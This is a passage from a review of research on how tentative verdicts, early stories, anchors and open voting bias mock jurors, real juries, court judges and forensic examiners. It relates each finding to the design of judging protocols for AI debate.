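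Miller and colleagues did not collect interim ratings from the silent group, so they could measure only what it finally chose, not how it read each fact. Their question about the leader was also gentle. It reminded participants that more information was coming and let them express doubt on a scale from 50% to 100%, whereas Bronfman and colleagues required a bare "above" or "below". This difference may partly explain why Bronfman and colleagues found that choosing mattered and Miller and colleagues did not. The other reason, presumably, is that Miller and colleagues' silent participants were choosing as they went along anyway.

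In another of their experiments, with 214 students, some could see all the earlier facts while they rated each new one, and others had to rely on memory. Those who could see the earlier facts distorted new ones by 1.08 points, against 0.30 for the others, apparently because seeing the strong opening fact again kept renewing their preference for the option it favoured. Their final choices were no more biased than the others', perhaps because they reconsidered the evidence once all of it was on the page. A debate judge who can see the transcript might likewise underrate each rebuttal as it arrives but recover at the end, provided she doesn't stop early.

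### Written answers and other people

None of these participants had to defend a choice in front of anyone. In the classic experiment on whether that matters, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955) asked students to judge the lengths of lines while other people gave wrong answers. Students who wrote their own judgment on a sheet of paper before hearing the others' answers went along with the errors much less often than students who wrote nothing. It made little difference whether they expected to throw the sheet away or had to sign it and hand it in. Writing on a pad and wiping it clean after each answer had a weaker effect.

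The result suggests that recording an answer matters a good deal and that showing it to others adds little. But the students' first judgments were usually right, and what they heard afterwards was wrong and came without reasons, so holding on was the correct response. A protocol designer might want this protection when a judge faces a confident debater who offers no arguments. The experiment didn't test whether people who had written down an answer would resist a sound refutation just as firmly.

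Research on escalating commitment studies people who stick with a decision they should abandon. In a typical experiment, a participant invests in a project, hears that it is doing badly and decides whether to put in more money. People who made the original decision usually reinvest more than people who had no part in it. In *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (2012), Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt asked whether the original decision-makers do this because they look for supportive information or because they judge the information they find in a biased way.

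In three experiments, people responsible for the failing decision searched for information no differently from anyone else. One of these was a larger replication of a widely cited 1987 study that had seemed to show a biased search. But responsible participants rated the information in a way that favoured reinvesting, and these ratings explained part of their extra spending. This bias in evaluation persisted in a fourth experiment, where the experimenters supplied the information. Schultze and colleagues had predicted this pattern, reasoning that people want to seem objective and can easily read equal numbers of items from both sides, but may not notice when they find the opposing items a little less convincing. Responsibility involves more than having recorded a verdict, because it also includes having preferred the option and being to blame for a loss. Still, the finding suggests that a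 judge who reads both debaters and asks them equally many questions may be discounting one of them.

People sometimes favor their earlier choice when they search for more evidence. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (2022) describes a visual task in which people could look again before deciding whether to revise a choice. They spent more of this second look on the option they had already chosen, especially if they were confident, and became more likely to keep it even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenter controlled what they saw. Bad news may explain why Schultze and colleagues found more even-handed search. An investor who has just lost money has an obvious reason to consult the critics, unlike someone who has had no feedback.

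The disappearance of the bias is harder to reconcile with the results of Bronfman and Talluri, whose participants were biased even though they had no control over the evidence. If control does matter, consultancy is more vulnerable to this bias than debate, because the judge has to draw out the opposing case with her own questions.

### From number streams to speeches

Unlike a debate, the number and dot tasks have a known correct weighting, so researchers can tell how far the second half of the evidence should have moved the participant. The tasks also show a bias in people with no reputation to protect and no stake in the answer. Because this bias doesn't depend on an audience, hiding verdicts from the debaters might leave some of the problem in place.

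But adding a ninth number to eight others doesn't change what the first eight mean, whereas a new argument can change the meaning of an earlier one. In the captain's story, the half-full tank changes what the cursing at the fuel gauge means, so the judge may have to reinterpret round one. This gives a committed judge more opportunity to explain the tank away, but it also gives an honest debater a chance to say exactly why the first impression was wrong. It is hard to know which effect matters more without using real arguments.

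The experiments are also a poor guide to how long the bias would last in a debate. Park and colleagues showed a new disc every 150 milliseconds, so the two discs affected by the bias spanned about a third of a second. If the bias fades with time, it will be gone before a debate judge has read the first line of the next speech. If it fades with each new piece of evidence, it could affect the next two speeches, which may be nearly all that remains of a three-round debate.

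## Mock-jury experiments on tentative verdicts

In a mock-jury experiment, participants read or watch a trial and then give a verdict. The task resembles a debate more than judging a stream of numbers does, because the evidence consists of testimony and argument from two opposing sides. Some of these experiments also track how jurors' interpretations of the evidence change during the trial.

### How researchers measure distortion

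Mock-jury researchers measure predecisional distortion much as Miller and colleagues did with gambles. After each item of evidence, the juror rates how strongly it favours guilt or innocence, says which verdict she is leaning towards, and reports how confident she is that this will be her final verdict.

The baseline again comes from a control group whose members rate the same items without developing a favourite. Marshall (2015), in *Predecisional Information Distortion of Trial Evidence*, had 106 people rate six items from 1 (not guilty) to 9 (guilty), each with its own crime, background and defendant. If the control group gives item $k$ an average of $\bar r_k$ and the juror gives it $r_k$, her distortion is

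$$d_k=s_{k-1}\,(r_k-\bar r_k)$$

where $s_{k-1}$ is +1 if she was leaning towards "guilty" before reading the item and −1 if she was leaning towards "not guilty". Suppose the control group gives some phone records a neutral 5. A juror who leans towards guilty and gives them 6 has a distortion of +1. One who leans the other way and gives them 6 has a distortion of −1. Researchers leave out the first item, since nobody has a leader yet.

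Naming the leader is itself a recorded verdict, though a mild one, since only the experimenter sees it and the juror can change it after the next item. So the method can't separate the effect of leaning from the effect of writing the leaning down. (In Miller and colleagues' gambling experiment, leaving the questions out made no significant difference to final choices.)

The score can also be positive when a juror's leaning has no influence on how she reads the evidence. Someone who distrusts defendants in general will lean towards guilty and also read most evidence as incriminating. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which side takes the early lead.

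### Students and prospective jurors

The American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001) describes two experiments in which Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo, then at Cornell University, applied the method to mock trials. In the first, 126 students read a civil case and 122 read a criminal one. They first watched a 20-minute video that Wisconsin shows to prospective jurors, which tells them not to reach "hasty opinions or conclusions". They then answered the three questions as they worked through the facts, the opening arguments and the witnesses' affidavits, and gave a verdict without looking back at the earlier material. The second experiment used the same method with 148 people from jury pools at the Kenosha County courthouse in Wisconsin.

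Some distortion towards the leading side appeared in 75% of the students and 85% of the prospective jurors, but random error alone would give about half of all people a positive score. Average distortion was about twice as large among the prospective jurors as among the students, and it grew with confidence in the leading verdict. Carlson and Russo thought that the prospective jurors arrived with firmer beliefs, became confident sooner and therefore distorted more. This explanation fits the link with confidence, but the results are also consistent with some people simply favouring one side throughout.

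Carlson and Russo advised that "any form of overall judgment should be delayed as long as possible". In a debate, this would mean removing the box where judges enter an early answer. But their experiments don't test this advice, because every participant said which side was leading before reaching a verdict.

Marshall's own experiment deals with the problem of people who favour one side from the start. She also suspected that Carlson and Russo's use of only ambiguous evidence had exaggerated the distortion, and that jurors might be more guarded if they knew who was trying to persuade them. After exclusions, 265 participants judged a man accused of embezzlement. Half read a strong item for the prosecution, then four neutral items, then a strong item for the defence. The other half read the items in reverse order. Some participants also learned which side had supplied each item.

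Participants read the later evidence as more favourable to whichever side had the strong opening item, and they distorted the final, opposing item most. Knowing the source did not reliably change this bias. The bias appeared at the second, fourth and sixth items but not at the third and fifth, perhaps because reversing the order put different items in those positions.

But the order had no detectable effect on verdicts. About 74% of participants acquitted, and those who read the strong prosecution item first were no more likely to convict. The final item may have been strong enough to sway participants even though they underrated it, or a general reluctance to convict may have hidden the effect. Either way, a judge can underrate a rebuttal and still give the same answer as she would without the bias.

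### A leaning that starts before the trial

News coverage can give jurors a leaning before they hear any evidence. In *Understanding pretrial publicity*, Hope, Memon and McGeorge (2004) had 116 students act as jurors, some of whom first read publicity hostile to the defendant. Those students convicted more often and distorted the testimony more in the prosecution's favour. The distortion statistically accounted for the effect of publicity on verdicts.

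*Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity* extends this to a longer delay and to publicity both for and against the defendant. Mock jurors read news articles that favored the defendant, went against the defendant, or were unrelated, and watched a videotaped murder trial a week later. Both kinds of publicity affected verdicts and distortion. Distortion again helped explain ratings of guilt, as did the jurors' emotions and how credible they found the defendant.

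The experimenters controlled who read which articles, but not who distorted the testimony. The articles might have led a juror both to read the testimony harshly and to convict, without the harsh reading causing the conviction. The experiments do establish that an outside anchor, in this case the articles, can skew how people read testimony. That anchor was in place before anyone gave a tentative verdict, so removing an early answer box would not remove it.

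### Coherence shifts

In the late 1990s, Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon began to study how people become certain about evenly balanced cases. Carbone (2015), in *It Must Have Been Him*, describes their procedure. Participants first rated arguments in short, unrelated scenarios, judging, for example, how likely an eyewitness was to be right. They then encountered the same arguments in a single trial, playing a junior judge who was waiting for advice from a senior one. They said which way they were leaning and rated the arguments again. The experimenters then told them the advice would not come and asked for a verdict and a final set of ratings.

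In the unrelated scenarios, participants' ratings of one argument were only weakly related to their ratings of another. During the trial, however, those who were going to acquit came to believe the defence's arguments more and the prosecution's less, and those who were going to convict did the opposite. Simon calls this a coherence shift. Participants split about evenly over the verdict, yet nearly all reported the highest or second-highest level of confidence.

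Some of this lining-up is reasonable. If fingerprints place a man at the scene, an alibi witness who puts him elsewhere is probably mistaken, and a careful juror should trust the witness less. But the juror makes an error if she then treats the weakened alibi as further evidence of his guilt, because that counts the fingerprints twice.

The shifts don't seem to depend on commitment. In one of Simon's follow-up experiments, participants thought they were doing a memory task and never had to decide the case, but their views of the evidence still shifted. This is hard to explain as people defending a choice.

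Carbone repeated the main experiment with 306 mock jurors, nearly all of them students, and corrected a flaw in it. The earlier studies had presented the same arguments for the same sides in the same order, so a juror who cared a lot about motive would always favour the side with the motive argument. Carbone used a murder case modelled on a real conviction that ended in a DNA exoneration, and randomised which items pointed to guilt and the order they came in. One juror might read that the fingerprints matched the defendant's, and another that they did not. After six items, the jurors gave a leaning and rated the evidence. They then read two ambiguous items, gave a verdict and rated everything again.

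On a scale from −7 (innocent) to 7 (guilty), people who eventually convicted gave the six items an average rating of 0.5 before the trial, 1.5 when they stated their leaning, and 1.9 at the end. Among those who acquitted, the average went from −0.8 to −1.5 and did not change after that. Most of the movement had happened by the time jurors stated a leaning. However, they rated the evidence at that same stage and had little left to read afterwards, so the timing is only suggestive.

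The ratings of the two ambiguous items are weaker evidence of bias than they first appear. Jurors leaning towards guilt rated the items 2.2 on average, and jurors leaning towards innocence rated them −0.8, but about half of this gap was already there when the same people rated similar items before the trial. Carbone also excluded from these averages 46 people, about 15% of those who gave a verdict, who changed sides after reading the ambiguous items. Leaving them out makes the jurors look more committed to their leanings than they were.

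Jurors could not tell how far their ratings had moved. When asked at the end to recall their first ratings, those who convicted remembered an average of 1.7, but the real average was 0.5. A debate judge who says that her reading of round one hasn't changed may well be wrong, and only a rating made at the time would show whether she is. This is a reason to record an early rating, even if only the experimenter sees it.

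The shifts also did not favour the side that went first. Among Carbone's jurors who received no special instructions, 73% acquitted when the defence evidence came second, compared with 48% when it came first. In an earlier experiment by Carbone, Steve Charman and others, the first item of evidence biased how people interpreted later items, but the last item influenced the verdict most. So a juror can interpret late evidence in a biased way and still give it too much weight in the verdict.

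### The story model

In *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986), the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie studied people from jury pools and offered a different account of what jurors do. They proposed that jurors first arrange the evidence into a story about what happened, then choose the available verdict that fits it best. As Marshall summarises the later version of the model, jurors choose the story that contradicts itself least, has the fewest missing parts and best matches how they think the world works.

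On this account, late evidence can lose its force even if a juror hasn't committed to anything, because a juror who already has a story more easily remembers and believes whatever fits it. OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) describes a memory test in which people who had voted not guilty remembered more of the statements belonging to the not-guilty story. They also falsely remembered more statements that nobody had made but that followed from that story. People who had voted guilty showed the same pattern for the guilty story.

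Pennington and Hastie then varied the order of the evidence. They presented each side's statements either in the order of that side's story or witness by witness, roughly as in the original trial, in all four combinations. Get Revising's *Pennington and Hastie order of testimony* reports that 130 students listened to a tape in separate cubicles and then answered questions. Convictions were most common, at 78%, when the prosecution's evidence was in story order and the defence's was witness by witness. They were least common when this arrangement was reversed. Carbone gives rounder figures of 70% and 30% for these two conditions.

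This is a large effect, and it doesn't depend on jurors having entered an early verdict. It also involves a different kind of order from the one in Marshall's or Carbone's experiments, because it came from how easily each side's evidence formed a story rather than from which side spoke first.

The story model and predecisional distortion overlap, since Carlson and Russo also suggested that people distort evidence because they need their beliefs to cohere. But they lead to different advice. If an early verdict biases the judge, a protocol should postpone the verdict. If the bias comes from an early story, postponing the verdict won't help, and the other side needs the chance to offer a better story. In the captain's debate, the half-full tank undermines the story that the ship was running dry but doesn't explain why the captain turned round. Debater B would presumably do better to combine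 the tank and the navigator's lie into a story that can replace the judge's first one.

Asking for verdicts along the way might make it harder for mock jurors to build a story. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who answer after every item keep a running total, while people who answer after a whole set of evidence look for an account that explains all of it. That would explain why Qiao and Lagnado found a recency effect only when people had judged the last set of evidence item by item.

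### Asking only some jurors for a leaning

Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, compared people who gave a tentative verdict with people who did not, a comparison the distortion studies lack. Participants judged an employee accused of stealing from a company safe. Halfway through the evidence, about half of them, chosen at random, had to say whether they leaned towards guilty or not guilty, while the others kept reading.

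In the first experiment, with 221 people, the question had no significant effect on verdicts or on the estimated probability of guilt. The second, with 332 people, presented the evidence in three different orders. The conviction rates below for people who had not given a leaning are calculated from the published regression.

| What came first | Convicted, no leaning asked for | Convicted, leaning asked for | Leaned towards guilty halfway |
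|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution evidence | 28% | 33% | 61% |
| A mixture | 41% | 45% | 27% |
| Defence evidence | 55% | 58% | 12% |

The side that presented last had the advantage, and its size was nearly the same whether people had recorded a leaning (25 percentage points) or not (27 points). If recording a leaning had committed people to the first side, the advantage should have been noticeably smaller among those who recorded one. Among people who gave a leaning after seeing only the defence evidence, 12% leaned towards guilty, but 58% of the same group later voted to convict.

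The experiment can't rule out a moderate effect of the question. Starting with the defence rather than the prosecution raised the estimated probability of guilt by 15 points without the question and by 11 with it. A rough 95% interval for the question's effect on that difference runs from an 18-point reduction to a 10-point increase. The question also required about as little commitment as a recorded verdict can. People answered anonymously and only once, and were told that their leaning was not binding.

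Engel and colleagues also measured coherence shifts by comparing ratings of the evidence before the case and after the verdict. People's ratings moved towards their verdict by 4% of the scale in the first experiment and 5% in the second, with no reliable difference between those who had stated a leaning and those who hadn't. Together with Simon's memory task, this is good evidence that people change their view of the evidence without having to declare a side.

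Their further conclusion, that people who give a provisional verdict later correct for the bias it creates, is weaker. It rests on the finding that people who began with the prosecution's evidence leaned more towards guilty halfway and less towards guilty at the end. People with no bias to correct would show the same pattern if they took the defence's evidence seriously. It is also unclear why people who leaned towards guilty halfway ended up with estimates 24 points higher than others who had read the evidence in the same order. Their early leaning may have kept their estimates high, or they may have found the case against the employee more convincing all along.

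Other experiments on trial order have produced conflicting results about which side benefits. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (a different Pennington), found the most guilty verdicts when the strongest prosecution witnesses and testimony came first. Engel and colleagues' review also includes a 1969 experiment by Stone, in which mock jurors marked a tentative verdict after each side's case and the first side had the advantage. Every juror marked one, so the experiment can't show whether marking verdicts caused the advantage. Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) did vary when people answered, and neither of their results suggests that early answers help the first speaker. They found recency whenever people judged after every item. People who answered only at the end showed recency only if they had received background information.

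### Instructions to keep an open mind

Most of Carlson and Russo's participants distorted the evidence even after a video warned them against forming early opinions. A warning would be the easiest remedy if people distort evidence without noticing, but this experiment can't show whether it reduced distortion, because everyone saw the video. Participants were also repeatedly asked afterward for the kind of early opinion the video had warned against.

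Studies that warned only some participants have mostly found no benefit from the warning. Phalen, Bettis and colleagues (2025), in *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like*, analysed three experiments with 2,041 mock jurors in civil cases. Jurors who felt more negatively about the defendant agreed more with the plaintiff's evidence, and less with the defence's, on unrelated matters. Some had first watched a court judge ask whether they could put their biases aside and apply the law, but this did not weaken the link between their feelings and how they read the evidence. *Pretrial publicity and civil cases* reports that, among 202 students, an admonition from the court judge also did not reduce the bias that publicity had created.

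In a more demanding test, Carbone had some jurors play devil's advocate after every item, writing down its flaws as the opposing lawyer would see them. They listed more than seven flaws on average, so they did take part, but their final ratings were no closer to neutral than anyone else's. Other jurors learned at the start that they would have to justify their verdict to the researcher in person and to lawyers in writing. Carbone expected this to make the shifts larger, because people would want to look consistent, but it made no difference. However, those jurors had to justify their final verdict, and nobody outside the experiment saw their earlier leaning.

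Simon did cut the coherence shifts by about half by asking participants, near the end of the trial, to consider that the other side might be right. Carbone points out that the shifts were not always large, which makes the size of the reduction hard to judge. The instruction may still have worked better than the devil's-advocate task because a juror who finds a flaw in each item can treat the flaws on her own side as minor, while supposing that the other verdict is correct forces her to work out how all the evidence could fit it. The story model would predict this difference. But the two instructions came at different points in the trial, so timing could be the real reason.

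None of these tests isolates the instruction Carlson and Russo recommended, which was to avoid leaning even slightly toward either side until the end. They cited unpublished evidence that people can avoid or greatly reduce the distortion once they know about it.

### Written cases and uncertain verdicts

Most of these mock jurors read short summaries alone, in under an hour. This differs greatly from a trial, where witnesses speak over days and jurors argue with one another before deciding, but it is closer to an AI debate, where one person usually reads text on a screen. A more serious problem is that mock jurors, unlike debate judges, can't ask questions, so nobody can correct a juror who has misread an item. Studies of real juries, including polls of jurors before deliberation, are a separate body of evidence.

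The right verdict is also usually impossible to determine. Simon and Carbone built cases that could go either way, so their results can show a change in how people read the evidence but not whether it led them to the wrong answer. Engel and colleagues, by contrast, used a version of their case in which the evidence, combined by Bayes' rule, made the employee more than 99.9% likely to be guilty. Among people who gave a leaning, average estimates ranged from 53% when the prosecution's evidence came first to 64% when the defence's did. All the groups gave the evidence far too little weight, and the error from order was small by comparison.

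Criminal jurors are supposed to convict only if they have no reasonable doubt. In Engel and colleagues' second experiment, many people who thought the employee was probably guilty must have acquitted him. A debate judge only has to pick the likelier answer. With average estimates of 53% and 64%, the typical judge would have correctly picked "guilty" in either order. But if the estimates had been ten points lower, the same difference between the two orders would have put one group's average on the wrong side of 50%.

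## Evidence from real juries, court judges and investigators

American courts have traditionally forbidden jurors to discuss a case before all the evidence is in. In 1995 Arizona began allowing jurors in civil trials to discuss the evidence during breaks, provided that all of them were in the room and that they reserved judgment on the outcome. Critics expected that jurors who said early on who should win would stick to that view, and that this would help plaintiffs, whose evidence comes first. The state's courts agreed to test the change in two field experiments.

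### Jurors who could talk during the trial

In the larger experiment, four Arizona courts randomly assigned all their civil jury trials between June 1997 and January 1998 either to allow discussion or to forbid it, according to *Speaking Rights*. Jurors, lawyers and court judges from 161 trials filled in questionnaires. Jurors who were allowed to talk reported forming opinions at about the same stage as the others and changing their minds about as often.

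This is reassuring, but the experiment varied only whether jurors were allowed to talk. About 31% of the juries that were allowed to talk never did, and 14% of the jurors who were supposed to keep quiet admitted talking to other jurors. Both would make any real effect of talking look smaller. The answers also depend on jurors remembering when they made up their minds, and Carbone's mock jurors remembered their earlier views poorly.

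Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues (2003), in *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials*, avoided the memory problem by filming 50 civil juries in Tucson during breaks and final deliberations. Thirty-seven juries were allowed to discuss the evidence during breaks, and 13 were not. The researchers counted every remark in which a juror said who should win or what the award should be, and every attempt to get other jurors to say so. They found none in the juries that were barred from discussion. Of the 35 juries that were allowed to talk and had a break in which to do so, 22 produced at least one such remark or attempt, with 201 in total.

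The remarks differed from those critics had feared. Seventy-nine per cent came after at least one defence witness had testified. Of the remarks about who was liable, two thirds favoured the defence.

The researchers then compared jurors' early remarks about liability with their final votes. In 11 of the 20 cases where this was possible, at least one juror had changed sides. So jurors can still change their minds after stating a verdict aloud to seven other people. But the figure counts cases, so a case counts as a change even if one juror switched and four did not. We also can't tell how many of these jurors would have switched if they had kept their early views to themselves, because video doesn't record unspoken views.

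Plaintiffs won 64% of the 28 jury cases with discussion and 67% of the 12 without. With so few juries, the data are compatible with a true difference of 30 percentage points in either direction.

Juries that made more early remarks about the verdict agreed less often with the court judge, which looks worrying. The judges had written down how they would decide before they knew the jury's verdict. Jury and judge agreed on who should win in 21 of the 22 cases where jurors made six or fewer early verdict remarks, but in only six of the ten where they made nine or more. A gap this large would occur by chance only about one time in 40 (calculated from the published counts). Two of the four disagreements in the second group look like a commitment effect. In both, jurors had talked during the trial as if the plaintiff could recover nothing unless the defendant was entirely to blame. They learned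 only at the end that they could divide the fault, and still found for the defendant.

A difficult case would also produce this pattern. The court judges rated the other two disputed cases as evenly balanced, and a close case should lead to both more arguing in the breaks and more disagreement afterwards. Also, nobody knows the right verdict in these trials, so a jury that disagrees with the court judge may have made a mistake or corrected the judge's.

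The trials were also an unusual selection. Lawyers and litigants had to consent to the filming, and only 22% of eligible trials took part. Parties tend to settle when they can predict the outcome, so few easy cases reach a jury. An effect that appears only when the evidence is lopsided could be missing from both experiments.

Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* describes a study which found that discussion before deliberation changed verdicts. Evidence that jurors heard after discussing the case had relatively more influence than evidence they heard before. If discussion had committed the jurors to a side, the later evidence should have had less influence.

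### What a first ballot predicts

The best-known finding about real juries is that the side with a majority on the first ballot usually wins, which seems at first to support the idea that people hold on to early verdicts. In the Chicago Jury Project, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct each jury's first vote. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies, reports that the first-ballot majority won more than 90% of the time. Kalven and Zeisel concluded that the outcome is mostly settled before deliberation starts.

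Waters and Hans (2009), in *A Jury of One*, found a similar pattern in a survey of 3,497 jurors who had just served on felony trials in four American courts. Juries convicted in 89% of cases where a large majority, such as eight of twelve, first voted to convict, and acquitted in 87% of cases where a large majority first voted to acquit.

But these facts about majorities imply that many individual jurors gave way. When a jury starts at eight to four for conviction and ends with a unanimous conviction, four jurors have abandoned their first vote. If voting committed jurors to their first position, divided juries would usually hang, but only about 6% of criminal juries in American state courts do.

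A model in Edwards (2026), in *Measuring Fairness*, makes the point more sharply. Deliberation proceeds in small steps. At each step one juror from each side wavers, and if $k$ of the $n$ jurors currently favour guilt, each waverer chooses "guilty" with probability

$$p_k=\frac{k-1}{2n}+\frac14$$

The probability $p_k$ that a waverer chooses "guilty" is the average of two numbers. One is the share of the jury on the guilty side, not counting that side's waverer, and the other is 0.5, because the waverer is evenly divided. If both waverers choose "guilty", the guilty side gains a vote. If both choose "not guilty", it loses one, and otherwise nothing changes. The steps repeat until everyone agrees. With ten of twelve votes for guilt, $p_k$ is 0.625, so the guilty side has a 39% chance of gaining a vote at the next step and a 14% chance of losing one.

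When run to the end of deliberation, the model gives a 96% chance of conviction starting from ten guilty votes, 72% from eight and 28% from six. In the model, how jurors move next depends only on the current count, not on how they voted before or for how long. The first ballot would therefore predict the verdict very well even if no juror felt bound by it.

The strength of the evidence also links first votes to final verdicts. *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials* (Hannaford-Agor, Garvey and colleagues) analysed the first votes of about 3,000 jurors and found that jurors were more likely to vote guilty when the case against the defendant was stronger. Evidence that convinced eight jurors before the first ballot will presumably convince some of the other four during deliberation.

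*Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations* (2017) offers the best archival support for something like commitment. It fits models to court records, mainly from civil trials in Oregon and California. In the model that fits best, jurors tend to join the majority, but unlike Edwards's forgetful jurors, they become harder to move the longer they have held their current opinion. However, the records contain only each jury's deliberation time and final vote, so the stubbornness is an inference. It also concerns how long a juror has held an opinion, which need not depend on whether she has declared it.

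When Waters and Hans asked jurors whether they had changed their minds, 62% said they had at least once, and 24% said they had done so during deliberation. Only 9% said they had started leaning toward one side during the opening statements. These figures also rely on recollection, but they suggest that jurors did not generally decide early and stop listening.

In the same survey, 351 jurors, or about 10%, said that alone they would have made a decision that conflicted with their jury's outcome. Of these, 269 had still voted with the majority. Some may have misread the question as asking for their opinion before deliberation. Even so, jurors can evidently change their public votes without changing their private opinions, so counting changed votes overstates how many people deliberation has persuaded. This matters for any group that votes openly, including a panel judging an AI debate.

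### Voting early, voting openly and voting in turn

In their 1983 book *Inside the Jury*, Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington distinguished two styles of deliberation. A verdict-driven jury votes at the start and then organizes its arguments around the verdicts, while an evidence-driven jury works through the evidence before voting. Devine and colleagues report that 28% of the mock juries in the book were verdict-driven, 35% were evidence-driven and the rest mixed the two styles.

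A verdict-driven jury votes right away, much like a single judge who enters an answer after round one. Devine and colleagues suspect that an immediate vote sorts people into factions and increases the pressure on the smaller one. Consistent with this, jurors in Waters and Hans's survey who privately disagreed with the outcome reported earlier first votes than jurors who agreed with it. But a jury that already senses a split may well call an early vote to find out where everyone stands. Among the filmed juries in Tucson, those with longer trials also tended to take their first vote later (a correlation of 0.61), so juries that vote early often have a simple case.

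Random assignment can separate these explanations, and Tatsuya Kameda assigned styles to mock civil juries in an experiment. The style affected the verdicts, but the direction of the effect depended on whether the law required both of two conditions for liability or only one. Stubbornness wouldn't reverse the effect this way. The two styles probably combine jurors' separate opinions differently.

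Experiments on polling, again mostly with mock juries, come closer to isolating the effect of being seen. Jurors' opinions shifted quickly at first and then settled when they voted in secret, but shifted slowly at first and then faster when they voted openly. This is roughly what we would expect if people dislike being the first to reverse themselves in front of others but don't mind doing so after several others have. In close cases, open voting left more twelve-person juries deadlocked but fewer six-person ones. In clear cases, it made no difference to verdicts.

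Voting one at a time also influences jurors, because later voters hear the earlier votes. James Davis and colleagues assembled evenly split six-person mock juries and controlled the order in which members voted. When the members who favoured acquittal voted first, 75% of the juries acquitted, compared with 61% when those who favoured conviction voted first and 69% when everyone voted at once. The fourth voter was under the most pressure. In a poll taken before any discussion, a juror who favoured acquittal and had just heard three guilty votes was about five times as likely to change her vote as a juror voting at the same time as the others.

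A verdict stated openly acts as an outside anchor for the people who hear it. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, students who had written down their own answers mostly resisted other people's wrong ones, which suggests that having everyone write an answer before anyone speaks could be a simple defence.

### Numbers put to court judges

Most research on bias in court judges concerns anchors. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 American federal magistrate judges. The judges read about a man severely injured in a road accident and said how much they would award him. Half of them first ruled on a request to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The request was plainly hopeless, and nearly all of them refused it. The judges who ruled on the request awarded an average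 of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 from those who had not seen it.

Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack did similar work on criminal sentences with German legal professionals. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), participants read about a shoplifter and rolled a pair of dice to determine the prosecutor's demand in months. The experimenters had loaded the dice to total either three or nine. Those who rolled three gave an average sentence of about five months, and those who rolled nine gave about eight. The dice carried no information about how serious the offence was, whereas a real prosecutor's demand may, which gives a court judge some reason to consider it.

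In an earlier paper, the same researchers found that defence lawyers also asked for longer sentences after hearing a higher demand from the prosecution. The defence speaks last and is supposed to counter the prosecution's demand, but its reply has already moved towards that demand.

In 2021 Piotr Bystranowski and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions, with 8,549 participants, many of them lay people. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations in studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, which would put the typical anchored answer beyond about 72% of the answers given without one. It was 0.91 in studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, where a larger effect is expected because the two anchors pull in opposite directions. The meta-analysis also found some signs of publication bias, so the true averages are probably lower, but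 the effect is not small even with a generous allowance for that bias.

These figures measure the effect of a number that participants had not chosen and had no reason to defend, so they aren't evidence that people stick to an early verdict. In the injury case, the court judges had just ruled that the claim could be worth more than $75,000. Commitment to that ruling should have left their awards unchanged or raised them, but the anchor lowered them. The experiments also generally give people no new evidence between the anchor and the answer, so they can't show whether anyone discounted later evidence.

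The legal studies also ask for amounts of money or months in prison, which have no natural midpoint, so an outside number can easily influence the answer. A debate judge who has to pick A or B might shift just as far in confidence and still give the same answer. The legal results apply most directly to a debate in which the judge sees someone else's probability before giving her own.

### Naming a suspect and recording a finding

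Barbara O'Brien tested something much closer to a recorded verdict in *Prime Suspect* (2009). In her laboratory experiments, lay people rather than detectives read a mock police file in which the early material pointed to one man. Some had to name a suspect partway through, and others did not. Those who named someone then showed more bias towards his guilt, both in how they interpreted the rest of the evidence and in which lines of inquiry they wanted to pursue. Having to list reasons why the suspect might be innocent reduced the bias, but having to think of additional suspects did not.

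O'Brien chose which participants had to name a suspect, so her result is better evidence for a commitment effect than anything from the jury room. It conflicts with the result of Engel and colleagues, whose mock jurors were no more biased after stating a leaning halfway through. This may be because O'Brien's participants picked a culprit themselves and then chose what to investigate, while Engel's answered a yes-or-no question about a man already on trial and had no investigation to direct. If so, naming a suspect is dangerous partly because it affects how people search for evidence.

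Forensic examiners usually have to interpret ambiguous evidence, such as a smudged fingerprint or a mixture of several people's DNA, and they may already know whom the police suspect. Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian (2011) took a DNA mixture from a real rape case and gave it to 17 examiners without telling them about the case. The original laboratory had concluded that it couldn't exclude a particular suspect. Only one of the 17 agreed, while twelve excluded the suspect and four called the sample inconclusive. The experiment tested professionals, but it was limited because the original analysts may have differed from the 17 in more than what they knew about the case. It also can't establish who was right.

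In laboratory experiments reported in *Confirmation Bias for Degraded Forensic Audio Evidence* (Giroux, 2022), ordinary listeners heard degraded recordings of harmless remarks. They more often misheard the remarks as incriminating if they believed that the speakers were criminal suspects, and more often still if they had first read an incriminating transcript. The standard Canadian jury instructions on transcripts reduced these errors when people heard the recording straight away, but made no difference after a week's delay.

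Sequential unmasking controls when examiners see potentially biasing information, so it doesn't depend on them remembering a warning. Dan Krane and colleagues proposed it for DNA work in 2008. The examiner first interprets the sample from the crime scene and writes down which genetic profiles could have contributed to it. She sees the suspect's profile only after that, and then compares the two. If she saw the profile first, she might treat a faint peak in the data as real because it matches the suspect, or dismiss it as noise because it doesn't. A later version by Dror and colleagues lets examiners revise their first reading after the comparison, but it limits the revisions and requires a record of them.

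Naming a suspect early made O'Brien's participants more biased, yet forensic laboratories have examiners record their findings early to protect against bias. A named suspect is a conclusion about the whole case, and reluctance to revise it does harm because the rest of the file is evidence that ought to be able to overturn it. An examiner records only what is in the sample, and reluctance to revise that record helps because the suspect's profile, which the examiner sees afterwards, has no bearing on what the sample contains.

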